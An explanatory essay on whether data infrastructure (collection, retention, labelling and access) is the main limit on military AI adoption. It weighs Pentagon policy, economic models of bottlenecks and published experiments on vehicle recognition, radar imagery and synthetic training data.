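# Data infrastructure as the bottleneck in military AI adoption

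## What the claim says and how military AI uses data

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for jobs such as spotting vehicles in drone video, predicting when an aircraft part will fail, or summarising intelligence reports. Most of it is now built with machine learning, in which engineers fit a model to many examples instead of writing out rules. An armed force's data infrastructure consists of the sensors that record these examples, the networks that carry them, the people who label them, and the contracts and secrecy rules that determine who may use them.

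Many officials and analysts believe that the speed at which armed forces adopt AI depends more on data infrastructure than on algorithms or compute (the processing power that trains and runs models). They say armed forces fail to record useful data, delete what they do record, leave it unlabelled, restrict access to it through secrecy rules or let contractors keep it, so even an excellent model has little usable data. Most of the public evidence concerns the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which since 2025 has also called itself the Department of War, and other armed forces may have different problems.

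### The strong form and the weak form

The strong form of the claim is that data is the main limit, or bottleneck: effort spent on data infrastructure would do more for military AI than the same effort spent on better models, more chips, recruitment or faster procurement. The weak form is that data is one of several limits, so an armed force that fixed its data would soon run into another. People often argue for the strong form with evidence that supports only the weak one. For example, the fact that a model fails without data doesn't show that data is the main limit, since a model also fails without electricity.

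Tom Stefanick comes close to the strong form of the claim in Brookings' *Why the AI revolution hasn’t swept the military*. Stefanick argues that internet companies get their data free, that their users label it with captions, hashtags and locations, and that hardly anyone tries to spoil it. Armed forces have to build special sensors, pay people to label the recordings, and deal with an enemy who hides things or plants false ones. A Military.com article, *The Biggest Mistake the Pentagon Made in Early AI Adoption* (2026), says more bluntly that fragmented data and old systems held performance back "long before algorithms entered the picture". Neither piece estimates what the same effort would have achieved elsewhere, and the strong form depends on that comparison.

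The weak form has more careful defenders. Sheppard, in *Accelerating the Defense Department's AI Adoption*, blamed a combination of shortcomings in technology, workforce, computing infrastructure, data and policy. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, sorts the obstacles into eight groups, including cultural inertia, slow bureaucracy and a weak industrial base. Data scarcity is one of four headings in the technical group. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, uses autonomous drones as the test case, and drones depend more on batteries, chips and factories than office software does.

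The plan that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, set out in January 2026 fits the weak form of the claim, although some of his language seemed to support the strong form. "AI is only as good as the data that feeds it," he said in the speech published as the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, and he complained that too much data was "stranded" in separate programme databases. But data was the last of his six points, and he also promised heavy spending on compute, special hiring powers and a team to remove bureaucratic obstacles.

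The Pentagon gave the job of making military data accessible to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon announced the office in late 2021 and formed it from several existing bodies, including the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the chief data officer's staff, the data platform Advana and the Maven programme. It became fully operational in 2022. In August 2025 the Pentagon's deputy secretary moved it under the research and engineering chief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new name follows a presidential order that federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead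 of "AI". It does not mark a technical milestone, as Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. The office still runs the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software through which commanders use AI. Nearly every public document about the office's work calls it the CDAO.

### From a drone's camera to a fielded model

Software that draws a box round every truck in a surveillance drone's footage of a road is a recognition model, a model trained for one narrow perception task. Project Maven, the US programme begun in 2017 to apply AI to drone and satellite imagery, started with this kind of problem. Stanley (2026), the head of the CDAO, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that intelligence analysts then typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone feeds for small anomalies. Maven's engineers hoped that a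 model could watch the feeds and alert an analyst when something turned up.

The first step is recording the footage, and problems can begin there. The drone may fly in the wrong season or over the wrong road. In Ukraine, according to Steckler, units have lowered the resolution of the images drones send to their pilots to make the drones harder to detect, which leaves poorer footage on the ground. Both sides there also put out inflatable and plywood decoys, so some of the trucks in the footage may be fake.

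Someone then has to store the footage. At thirty frames a second, an hour of video comes to 108,000 frames, and a unit that needed it for tonight's patrol has little reason to keep it. Legal limits, as well as lack of space, can lead to deletion. Rohlfing (2026), in *Drone Threats Are Evolving; Data Retention Rules Are Not*, describes a US law on signals that the military intercepts from drones near its domestic bases. The Pentagon may keep those records for at most 180 days unless the secretary extends the period. Since the defence authorisation act for 2026, it may keep them only for purposes such as a prosecution, a current security operation or litigation. The law covers intercepted communications, not the drone video in this example, but in both cases useful records can be lost. Congress wanted to protect privacy, but Rohlfing, a serving naval officer, thinks the limits harm defence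 too much.

The file then has to reach the people who will build the model. In 2018 an officer at AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation office, described a project in which people carried 10-terabyte hard drives around the country to collect data. Government Executive's *There's a Big Obstacle to the Pentagon's New Strategy* (2019) reports his account, including his complaint that the databases lacked what he needed.

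Secrecy makes data harder to move. The US government classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret, according to the damage its disclosure would do, and keeps separate networks for different levels: NIPRNet for unclassified work, SIPRNet for secret and JWICS for top secret. Someone has to review a file before it can move to a network with a lower classification. Cloud services have a parallel scale of "Impact Levels". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 6 goes up to secret, as Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains. Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) calls a "semi-official" term, refers to even more sensitive networks. If the drone's video is on a secret network, the labellers need clearances and the chips used for training have to be on that network too.

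Labelling means marking examples with the right answer, in this case a box round each truck. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so nobody labels all 108,000, but even a sample takes many hours, and labellers need training to tell a fuel truck from a missile carrier. The company Enabled Intelligence sells labelled footage. According to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026), the company's newest collection has labels for objects in the air, types of vehicle and activity on the ground. In 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs parts of Maven, gave the firm a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over seven years. The firm's chief executive says such footage is only valuable after "the hard work of making it usable". He has a commercial interest in that claim, but the size of the contract suggests that the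 agency agrees.

Training turns labels into a model. The model is a function f with millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. For each frame xᵢ it proposes boxes, and a penalty L measures how far they fall from the labeller's boxes yᵢ. Training searches for the θ that minimizes the sum of L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) over all frames. An unlabelled frame has no yᵢ, so it drops out of the sum. Engineers can use unlabelled video for preliminary training, but only labels connect the result to the word "truck". The parameters will also fit flaws in the labelled data, such as careless labels or trucks shown only on dry ground in July.

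Engineers then test the model on labelled frames that they held back from training. A common rule counts a box as correct if its overlap with the labeller's box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. Precision is the share of the model's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real trucks that it found. Both figures will overstate the model's performance if the held-back frames come from the same flight as the training frames. Engineers need separate tests for hostile conditions. Sheppard cites researchers who made a vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit by putting a sticker on it. Sheppard warned in 2020 that the Pentagon had no system for testing AI against such tricks.

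Training a model means going through the examples many times in a data centre. Once the model passes testing and is put to use, it processes each frame once, but it has to keep pace with the camera, often on a small chip with a small battery. According to Steckler, the best object-detection models that fit on such hardware perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. The Pentagon's planned computing network also separates training from use. Stanley describes national centres of more than 100 megawatts to train the largest models, regional centres to adjust models to local data, and portable units of up to one megawatt to run them near the fighting.

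The model's output also has to reach someone who can act on it, and better labels do not solve that problem. Stanley told Congress that the world's best vision models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow" in which analysts switch between eight disconnected screens.

Using a model should produce new data. When an analyst deletes a box that the model drew in error, the correction becomes a new label if the software saves it and a network carries it back to the engineers. The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) set out this kind of feedback loop between users, developers and testers. Hegseth asked for feedback "within days not years" in the AI strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued in January. Without feedback, the model becomes less accurate as the enemy repaints its trucks or builds better decoys.

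### Models that arrive already trained

The military receives general-purpose models such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini as finished products. Companies train them mostly on public and commercial data, and the models can do many tasks from written instructions. Under the January memo, the CDAO must get new models to users within 30 days of their public release. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on secret and more sensitive networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists the companies.

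Many uses of such a model don't require anyone to draw boxes. If a logistics officer asks which units in a region are short of fuel pumps, software typically searches the records the officer is allowed to see and copies the relevant passages into the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them. The model's parameters do not change, but it needs a connection to the right documents and feeds. If half of the maintenance records sit on another network, the answer will be wrong because it omits them, though it may read just as smoothly. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Officials Say Agentic AI Success Hinges on Data Integration* quotes David Markowitz, the Army's chief data and analytics officer, as saying that speed depended less on having the best algorithm than on how easily the Army could fit AI agents into its workflow.

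Compute remains a limit here as well, since the model has to run on chips inside the secret network. A commentary from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that once rivals share the same algorithmic ideas, physical infrastructure and skilled people decide who fields AI first. Labels are also still needed, because someone has to write down the correct answers to military questions to test whether a general-purpose model gets them right. The two types of model are now used together. Steckler notes that Maven relied mainly on recognition models for years and has recently added general-purpose ones.

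### Four barriers that go by the name of "data"

Sheppard wrote that the military often does not gather the data it needs, and that what it has is "dirty", meaning siloed, flawed and unstructured. Because "dirty" covers at least three different problems, it is more useful to separate four barriers. Collection fails when nobody records an event. Retention fails when someone deletes or overwrites the recording. Labelling fails when the recording survives but nobody has marked what is in it. Access fails when the data exists, and may even be well labelled, but the person or model that needs it cannot get it.

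Fixing one of these problems does little for the others, and the fixes take very different amounts of time. A senior official can sometimes grant access to a database with a signature. Labelling takes months and costs money. A better retention rule helps only from the day it starts, because nobody can restore overwritten video. Collection may need new sensors, or an enemy who uses the equipment where a camera can film it. Commercial data seldom fills the gap. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of work at Georgetown University, reports that such data is often useless for military AI and that the amount of data a country holds does not translate directly into power.

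A single remark can describe several barriers. In 2024, the manager of Project Linchpin, the Army's main effort to build and deliver AI models, said the service's data was "spread out all over the place" and "not labeled". An order to share data would help with the first problem, which is one of access, but the data would still need to be labeled. The Navy's problem starts earlier, when data is collected. Steckler cites a technology chief on one of the Navy's AI task forces who said the service captures "miniscule percentages" of the data its warships produce.

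Pentagon policy has concentrated on access. Its 2020 data strategy set seven goals, which the 2023 strategy kept: data should be visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure. All seven describe data that has already been collected and stored, although the 2023 strategy mentions collection and storage elsewhere. The January 2026 memo goes further on access. It gave every part of the Pentagon 30 days to hand over a catalogue of its data, and it requires any office that refuses a CDAO request to justify the refusal within seven days.

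Those measures suit general-purpose models, which mostly lack access to data, but do less for a recognition model that lacks labelled pictures of a new enemy vehicle. Contracts also limit access by defining the government's data rights, meaning what it may do with the data, labels and trained models that a company holds or makes. A memo to Pentagon offices cannot by itself release material that a contract leaves with the contractor.

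## Theory: when one input holds back the rest

Armed forces can fail to collect, keep, label or share data, and an official with a limited budget has to decide which failure to fix first, or whether to buy a better model instead. Economists would use a marginal test: they would increase spending on each input in turn by the same amount, say a million dollars, while holding the others fixed, and measure how much output rises. The input that raises output most is the bottleneck.

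If output Y depends on inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the marginal gain from effort e on input i is (∂Y/∂xᵢ) × (dxᵢ/de). The first factor measures how strongly output responds to the input, and the second how far the effort moves the input. People arguing about military data usually consider only the first. Video of a rival's newest tank in combat might improve a recognition model more than anything else could, but if no amount of money can get that video, the money should go elsewhere. Opening an existing database may help less but still be the better choice when it takes only a signature.

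According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, the typical analyst spends up to 80 percent of the time finding, accessing and cleaning data. At 80 percent, a question that takes ten hours to answer requires eight hours of data work and two of analysis. Software that made the analysis instant would save two hours and let the analyst answer 25 percent more questions in the same time. Halving the data work would save four hours and allow 67 percent more. The 80 percent figure is based on the author's conversations with analysts, not on timesheets, and the comparison leaves out the cost of halving the data work.

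### Fixed proportions and substitutes

The test gives very different results depending on whether one input can replace another. Suppose each recognition model requires 10,000 labelled images and 100 hours on a computing cluster. A team with 50,000 images and 2,000 cluster-hours has enough images for five models and enough computing time for twenty, so it can build only five. More computing time would not increase output, but doubling the images would double it. Economists call this production in fixed proportions. With 200,000 images, the team could build twenty models and would use all its computing time, so further images would help only if it also got more computing time.

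Most inputs are less rigid than fixed proportions imply. The standard way to model them is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, Y = [a·x^ρ + (1−a)·z^ρ]^(1/ρ), in which ρ sets how easily x and z replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity the function approaches fixed proportions. With ρ = −1, equal weights, one unit of data (x) and four of compute (z), output is 1.6. Doubling the data raises output by 67 percent and doubling the compute raises it by 11 percent, so data is the bottleneck even though more compute still helps.

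Work that passes through many steps can behave this way overall. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps carried out by people or AI, and show that it has a CES form at the level of the whole economy. In their model, improvements in AI quality also produce uneven gains, because an AI can run several neighbouring steps as an unbroken chain. Better AI might change little until it can handle the step that used to send the work back to a person. The marginal test covers only small changes from an organisation's current position, so it can miss such a jump.

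### Ten usable hours out of a thousand

In a hypothetical example, a drone unit records 1,000 hours of video and keeps 40 percent, or 400 hours. Developers can reach 25 percent of those, or 100 hours, because the rest sits on networks they can't enter or with contractors. Labellers have marked 10 percent of the video developers can reach, which leaves 10 usable hours. Doubling any one of these three shares would double the usable video to 20 hours, and doubling all three would raise it to 80, but doubling the compute would leave it at 10. This arithmetic shows why so many people believe the strong form of the data claim.

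The calculation does not single out one barrier, though. Raising any share by a given percentage raises the result by the same percentage, so the lowest share is not automatically the bottleneck. Which one is depends on the resources needed to raise each share. The shares also differ in how far they can rise. Keeping every hour would bring the yield to 25, opening every file to 40, and labelling everything within reach to 100.

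This also assumes that the labellers always get through 10 percent of whatever the developers can reach. If they can label only ten hours in total, they will still label ten after the unit doubles its storage, and labelling is then the only bottleneck of the three. A general-purpose model that could do the job without new labels would make all 100 hours useful at once, so a better model would have eased what looked like a data problem.

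### What a better model is worth in labels

Commanders care more about a model's error rate than about hours of video. Suppose the error rate E falls with the number of labels n according to E = A·n^(−0.3), where A is lower for a better model. Halving the error rate then takes 2^(1/0.3), or about 10, times as many labels. A better model that makes 30 percent fewer errors on the same labels gives the same improvement as training the original model on (1/0.7)^(1/0.3), or about 3.3, times as many labels.

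The exponent of 0.3 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. With an exponent of 0.5, halving the error takes four times as many labels, and using the better model is equivalent to only doubling the labels. With an exponent of 0.1, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many labels, and using the better model is equivalent to having 35 times as many. The exponent for a particular task can only be determined by measuring its learning curve.

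Combining the two examples gives the drone unit a harder choice between more labels and a better model. Going from 10 labelled hours to 20 cuts its errors by about 19 percent. The better model cuts them by 30 percent with no new labels, and the unit would need roughly 33 labelled hours in total to match that with its current model. If a company has already built the better model and will license it cheaply, the model is the better use of the next dollar. If the unit would have to pay for the research itself, the labels probably are.

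The formula treats all labels as interchangeable, so it overstates the benefit of both options. If the task is to recognize trucks in snow, more summer pictures of trucks will not help much, and neither will a model that learns more efficiently from them.

### Cheaper prediction and what goes with it

The most influential theory of data in military AI says that the inputs to a decision are complements, meaning that more of one makes the others more valuable. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Goldfarb and the political scientist Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in an image is a truck. Judgement means deciding what matters, such as how much risk to civilians a strike can justify. Machine learning makes prediction easier to obtain, which increases demand for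 data and judgement, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper. In a longer version, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), published in the journal *International Security*, they warn that good data or clear judgement may be lacking in war.

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data there is and how easily someone can state the goal in advance. Logistics and administration have plentiful data and clear goals, so machines can take over much of the work. Intelligence analysis has plentiful data but contested goals, so people have to guide and check the machines. Strategy and command have poor data and contested goals and stay with people. Targeting can have a clear goal but poor data, which they consider risky because an autonomous weapon may fire on civilians or friendly troops. A shortage of data doesn't always slow adoption, because a force in a hurry may field the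 weapon anyway and have accidents. The number of fielded systems is therefore a poor measure of whether data is holding AI back.

The theory's claim about data depends on prediction and data being complements, but in the learning-curve example they partly replace each other. One more label cuts the error by about 0.3·E/n, so a model with 30 percent less error makes each further label worth 30 percent less on that task. A defender of the theory can reply that better models get used for more tasks, and each new task needs its own data. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* sets out the same theory and cites Amazon, Uber, Facebook and FedEx as firms that benefited from AI because they invested in data and chose carefully what to predict. These are well-known successes, and the list includes no firms that spent as much on data and gained little.

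Gans and Goldfarb (2026) develop a stricter version of this theory in *O-Ring Automation*, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. They study work in which the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, much as the shares were in the drone example. When a machine takes over one task, workers put the time they save into the remaining tasks, which become more valuable. A firm may also have to automate several tasks together to gain anything, even when the machines improve smoothly.

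That last result shows a weakness in the marginal test, which changes one input at a time. Suppose analysts will use a detection tool only if it is accurate and appears on the screen they already work from. Neither better labels alone nor adding the tool to that screen alone would increase use. The test would show no effect from either change, although making both would transform the analysts' work. So when a single data reform achieves nothing, that is weaker evidence that the reform is unimportant than it seems.

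### Data for one job at a time

*Messier than Oil*, a 2020 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that the advantage in any one military AI application goes to the country that first has the relevant data stored, cleaned, labelled and ready for training. Chahal, Fedasiuk and Flynn examined the idea, implied by calling data "the new oil", that a country can stockpile data and use it for anything. They asked whether China's large population and extensive surveillance give it a general advantage over the United States in military AI, and concluded that total data volume is the wrong measure.

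In the drone example, a country that records 10,000 hours, of which its developers can reach 1,000 and it labels 1 percent of those, has the same 10 usable hours as the country that recorded only 1,000. A military may also have no single data bottleneck, since a navy could have ample engine records and almost no labelled sonar data.

CSET's doubts about commercial data are still plausible for tanks. A self-driving tank in a shell-pocked landscape, the example in *The Geopolitics of Data*, would learn nothing from civilian traffic data. The doubts now look weak for text, because the Pentagon uses commercially trained models for work that closely resembles office work. The paper did allow for something like this. It noted that newer methods might make huge real-world datasets less important, but left open whether those methods would suit military needs.

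A recent theory gives data a more central role. In *From Data to Victory* (2026), Goldman, a strategist at the National Security Agency, and Grossman, a data scientist at the University of Chicago, argue that armed forces are wrong to chase ever more powerful models. They recommend a model that is good enough, built by people who understand the data well, and put to work quickly. They think better data can make up for having less of it, and they call the lack of large amounts of high-quality warfighting data "a fundamental limitation".

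Their examples give this only partial support. In one, small specialised models found some of the same software security flaws as Anthropic's much larger Mythos model. But Goldman and Grossman themselves observe that models do well with code because so much of it is online and the answers are easy to check, and neither holds for combat. Their other main example is the Ukrainian drone that locks onto a patch of pixels and keeps flying towards it after jamming cuts the pilot's signal. Expensive weapons have used that technique since the 1970s. It has since become cheaper to put on a small drone, which has more to do with hardware and engineering than with data. Their list of common reasons for failure also fits the weak form of the data claim better than the strong one, because it begins with poor data but goes on to inadequate computing infrastructure, inaccurate models, models that never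 leave the laboratory, poor integration and poor user training.

### Organisations and skills

Political scientists who study military innovation mostly look for the bottleneck somewhere other than data. Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory seeks to explain why some armed forces take up new ways of fighting and others don't. According to *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of his book, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation able to change its recruiting, training or operations.

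Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but used it mainly to launch spotter planes for its battleships. Japan and the United States had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applied this reasoning to AI. He expected tools like Project Maven to be fairly easy to adopt, because software that watches drone footage threatens no high-status job, and swarms of cheap drones that replace piloted aircraft to meet far more resistance. His example is the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on carriers by itself. The US Navy chose instead to fund a refuelling drone that supports piloted jets.

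Data has little place in this account. Horowitz discusses the cost of compute at length, and in the ChinaTalk interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare* he blamed slow American adoption on old bureaucracy, budgeting systems and relations between the president's administration and Congress. The omission matters less than it seems, since many data problems are organisational. Analysts could call an office's refusal to open its database either a data barrier or a bureaucratic one. Theories about organisations can also become circular. Horowitz concedes this about arguments from culture, because it can be hard to tell whether an organisation can adopt a technology until it has tried.

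In *Engines of power* (2023), Ding and Dafoe compare AI with electricity. They think that technologies with so many uses take decades to pay off and favour forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry and many trained people. They disagree with Horowitz, who had suggested that AI driven by commercial companies could spread quickly and narrow the gaps between armed forces. A book by Ding, as O'Reilly summarises it, calls the education and training behind a skilled workforce "skill infrastructure".

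The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority on board. Before the First World War, the US Army paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month, when a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. Russia's electrical industry was weak, and one of its two main armies at the battle of Tannenberg in 1914 had only 25 telephones. Yet Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines than in electrification. Ding and Dafoe argue that general backwardness therefore can't explain the gap in electrification, which needs widespread skills, while a submarine force needs only a narrow group of specialists.

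The comparison with electricity is clever, but it covers only one pair of countries and cannot test the claim about data, because electricity had no equivalent of training data. A radio set did not need thousands of labelled examples of the enemy before it worked, and it did not stop working when the enemy repainted its trucks. The forecast that military AI might take until about the 2050s to mature also looks late for software, given how fast the Pentagon now wants new models in use. Ding and Dafoe fairly reply that buying one dynamo did not amount to electrifying an army. They also cite evidence that each such technology has taken less time to produce benefits than the one before.

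Testing, rather than data, could be the input that holds back the rest. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends testing AI systems as the military tests junior staff officers, on whether they grasp a commander's intent and cope with ambiguity. Such tests need agreed answers, so part of the testing problem is a data-labelling problem.

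### What the theories predict

These theories are easier to tell apart when each has to say what would happen if only one thing changed.

| Theory | Much better data, same organisation and models | Much better models, same data | Where adoption should be slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data as the main bottleneck | Accuracy and use rise quickly | Little changes | Tasks with the least usable data |
| Prediction and its complements | Large gains in logistics, small ones in command | Demand grows for data and for people with good judgement | Strategy and command |
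| Data specific to each application | Gains only in the task that the data describes | Small gains where military conditions differ from civilian ones | Tasks with no civilian counterpart |
| Adoption capacity | Little changes where a tool threatens high-status jobs | Quick uptake where a tool fits existing roles | Changes to the structure of the force, such as swarms |
| Diffusion of general-purpose technology | Slow gains, larger where engineers are plentiful | Many small gains spread over decades | Forces with weak links to civilian industry |

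Real events usually change several things at once. The Pentagon's January 2026 memo addressed data, models and bureaucracy together, so any improvement that followed would fit several rows of the table. Cases where the theories predict different outcomes are more useful, and Project Maven is one. Its first tools needed enormous amounts of labelling but disrupted almost nobody's career. Adoption-capacity theory therefore predicts that Maven would spread easily, while the strong data claim predicts that it would stall until the labels arrived.

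## Experiments: more labelled data against better models

Project Maven's footage and labels are secret, so researchers comparing the value of more labels with that of better models use public substitutes, such as web photographs of tanks, radar images of parked vehicles, and satellite pictures of towns after a disaster. The better experiments come close to the marginal test because they change one input and hold the rest fixed. Most of them score a detector by its mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 100 and averages it over the types of object. The lenient version accepts any box that meets the half-overlap rule, while the strict version averages the score over overlap thresholds from half to 95 percent.

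### How accuracy rises with the number of labels

In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO trained a detector to tell apart fifteen types of military vehicle, such as the Leopard tank and the BTR-80 troop carrier. They collected 959 photographs from the web and kept 449 for testing. The detector scored 62.9 on the lenient measure when trained on 8 labelled photographs of each type, and 83.1 when trained on 24 of each, an increase of only 240 photographs in total.

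If the error rate is 100 minus the score, tripling the labels cut it from 37.1 to 16.9, which implies an exponent of about 0.7. The strict scores from the same runs imply about 0.57. Both are well above the 0.3 in the drone unit's example. At 0.7, halving the error takes about 2.7 times as many labels, compared with ten times as many at 0.3. But two points are too few to tell where the curve flattens, and steep gains are common when a model has seen only a handful of examples.

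In a much larger experiment, *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025), researchers trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on between 5,000 and a million satellite images from the company Maxar. They measured a far lower exponent, 0.03, which means that doubling the images cuts the error by 2 percent, and halving the error would take about ten billion times as many images. They also compared models of 86 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the same images and found no benefit from size. They concluded that data was the limit and advised collecting images from new places and new sensors instead of more of the same kind.

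The 0.03 figure deserves little weight. The researchers left out three of the six runs because they got stuck early; with all six, dataset size explains only 18 percent of the variation. Their formula includes a minimum error, but the straight line they fitted ignores it, which makes the exponent look smaller than it is. The test of model size also put large models at a disadvantage, since every model got the same amount of training. And if neither more images nor bigger models reduced the error much, the result is weak evidence that data in particular was the limit.

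The two exponents also describe different kinds of data. The Maxar model learned by filling in hidden patches of its images, so its exponent describes unlabelled images, while Fokkinga and colleagues varied the number of labelled ones. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) points out that an exponent means little until someone specifies whether it refers to data, compute or parameters.

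The same work offers a reason some curves are much flatter than others. Suppose a model masters each kind of situation once it has seen one example. With 1,000 equally common kinds, the share it has not mastered falls exponentially, to 37 percent after 1,000 examples and 5 percent after 3,000. If a few kinds are common and the rest increasingly rare, the share follows a power law and falls far more slowly. Military footage looks more like the second case, with thousands of ordinary trucks for every new type of jammer, so labelling a random sample mostly adds more trucks. Under some conditions, choosing which examples to label can restore the faster curve.

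An armed force can also estimate its own learning curve before it pays for labels, so it doesn't need to know the exponent in advance. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) used a pretrained model on chest X-rays and fitted a power law to the results from small training sets. The slope at about 50 labelled images was a good guide to the level at which accuracy eventually flattened out. But the forecast holds only while later images resemble the first ones, and in war they often don't.

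### When the scene, the angle or the disguise changes

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images from radar echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years its main test of vehicle recognition has been MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle that two US defence research agencies released in the late 1990s. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern network on 3,671 of these images, and it identified 99.1 percent of the test vehicles. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained the network again. It still identified 73.3 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The ground around the vehicles was enough to tell most of them apart, because the training and test images share the same backgrounds.

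ATRNet-STAR is a newer and larger radar set, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Shaya trained a network on the two simplest scenes. It recognised 96.8 percent of vehicles in new images from those scenes, but 22.8 percent in the other three (a factory, a town and a wood). Hiding the background raised the second figure to 30.8 percent, so the background was misleading the network in unfamiliar scenes. The test was harsh because 29 of the 40 types appeared in only one of the training scenes.

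Shaya also varied how steeply the radar looked down. Every network trained on 230 images per vehicle type, so only the choice of angles differed. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 percent on new images from that angle. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Spreading the 230 images over more angles did not help on average and sometimes hurt. A network trained only at 30 degrees recognised 71.0 percent of vehicles at 45 degrees, while one trained on half 15-degree and half 30-degree images recognised 63.9 percent.

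Labels for some vehicles can even make a model worse at recognising others. In one test, the network had images at the test angle for all but a few vehicle types. At a gap of 45 degrees, it recognised 9.0 percent of the vehicles in those few types, compared with 22.4 percent when it had no images at the test angle for any type. It mostly mistook them for types that had such images. An army that labels thousands more pictures of familiar tanks could therefore make its model more likely to mistake a new enemy tank for a familiar one.

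Models that assess building damage from satellite images show similar failures across regions. The xBD dataset, which the Pentagon's xView2 challenge used, covers nineteen disasters and more than 850,000 labelled buildings, according to *HASTE* (2026). In the challenge's standard test, images from the same disaster appear in both the training and the test sets. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) also tested models on disasters left out of the training data. The model that did best on the standard test generalised poorly to new disasters and a simpler one held up better, so a buyer who relied on the benchmark score would have chosen the worse model for new disasters. The researchers suspect that the stronger model had memorised features of particular places.

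Varied data helped more than repetitive data. *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026) trained some models on xBD and others only on floods in Pakistan. The xBD models performed much worse on floods, a hurricane and an earthquake from outside their training data, but they generally transferred better than the Pakistan models. Better modelling also helped, and one set of changes raised the Pakistan models' score on xBD by almost 10 percent.

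Responders can avoid some of this by training a new model on fresh labels after each disaster, as a team did after the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey. *HASTE* cites an outside check of that model on health facilities, in which it raised few false alarms but missed many damaged buildings.

Infrared footage from drones changes with altitude, weather and time of day, and *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes substantial shifts even within single datasets. Enemies also change how their vehicles look by camouflaging them. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles. On the strict measure, it scored 86.6 for uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 for vehicles under branches, nets or multi-spectral covers, which hide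 a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. Branches lowered the score most and multi-spectral covers least. The exact figures are uncertain because the camouflaged test set had only 303 web photographs of seven vehicle types, but a loss of about 30 points is too large to be sampling error.

### Synthetic images

If real pictures of a disguised or rare vehicle are scarce, developers can make artificial ones. Fokkinga and colleagues compared two methods, each with 150 artificial images per vehicle type. One rendered 3D computer models of the vehicles in varied settings. The other adapted an image generator called FLUX with the same 8 or 24 real photographs that the detector used. A detector trained only on the 3D renderings scored 26.6 on real photographs, far too low to replace real data. Detectors trained on a mixture of real and artificial images scored much higher.

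| Training images | Score with 8 real photos per type | Score with 24 real photos per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| FLUX images only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Real and FLUX images | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and 3D renderings | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, 3D renderings and FLUX images guided by 3D outlines | 82.7 | 89.3 |

According to the experiment's learning curve, adding 3D renderings to 8 real photographs helped about as much as adding 8 more real photographs. With the richest mixture, 8 real photographs did as well as 24. The renderings added 15 points when real photographs were scarce and 5 when there were more, as one would expect if real and synthetic images partly replace each other. The best mixtures also depend on an accurate 3D model of the vehicle, and for a new enemy vehicle somebody has to collect the information to build one.

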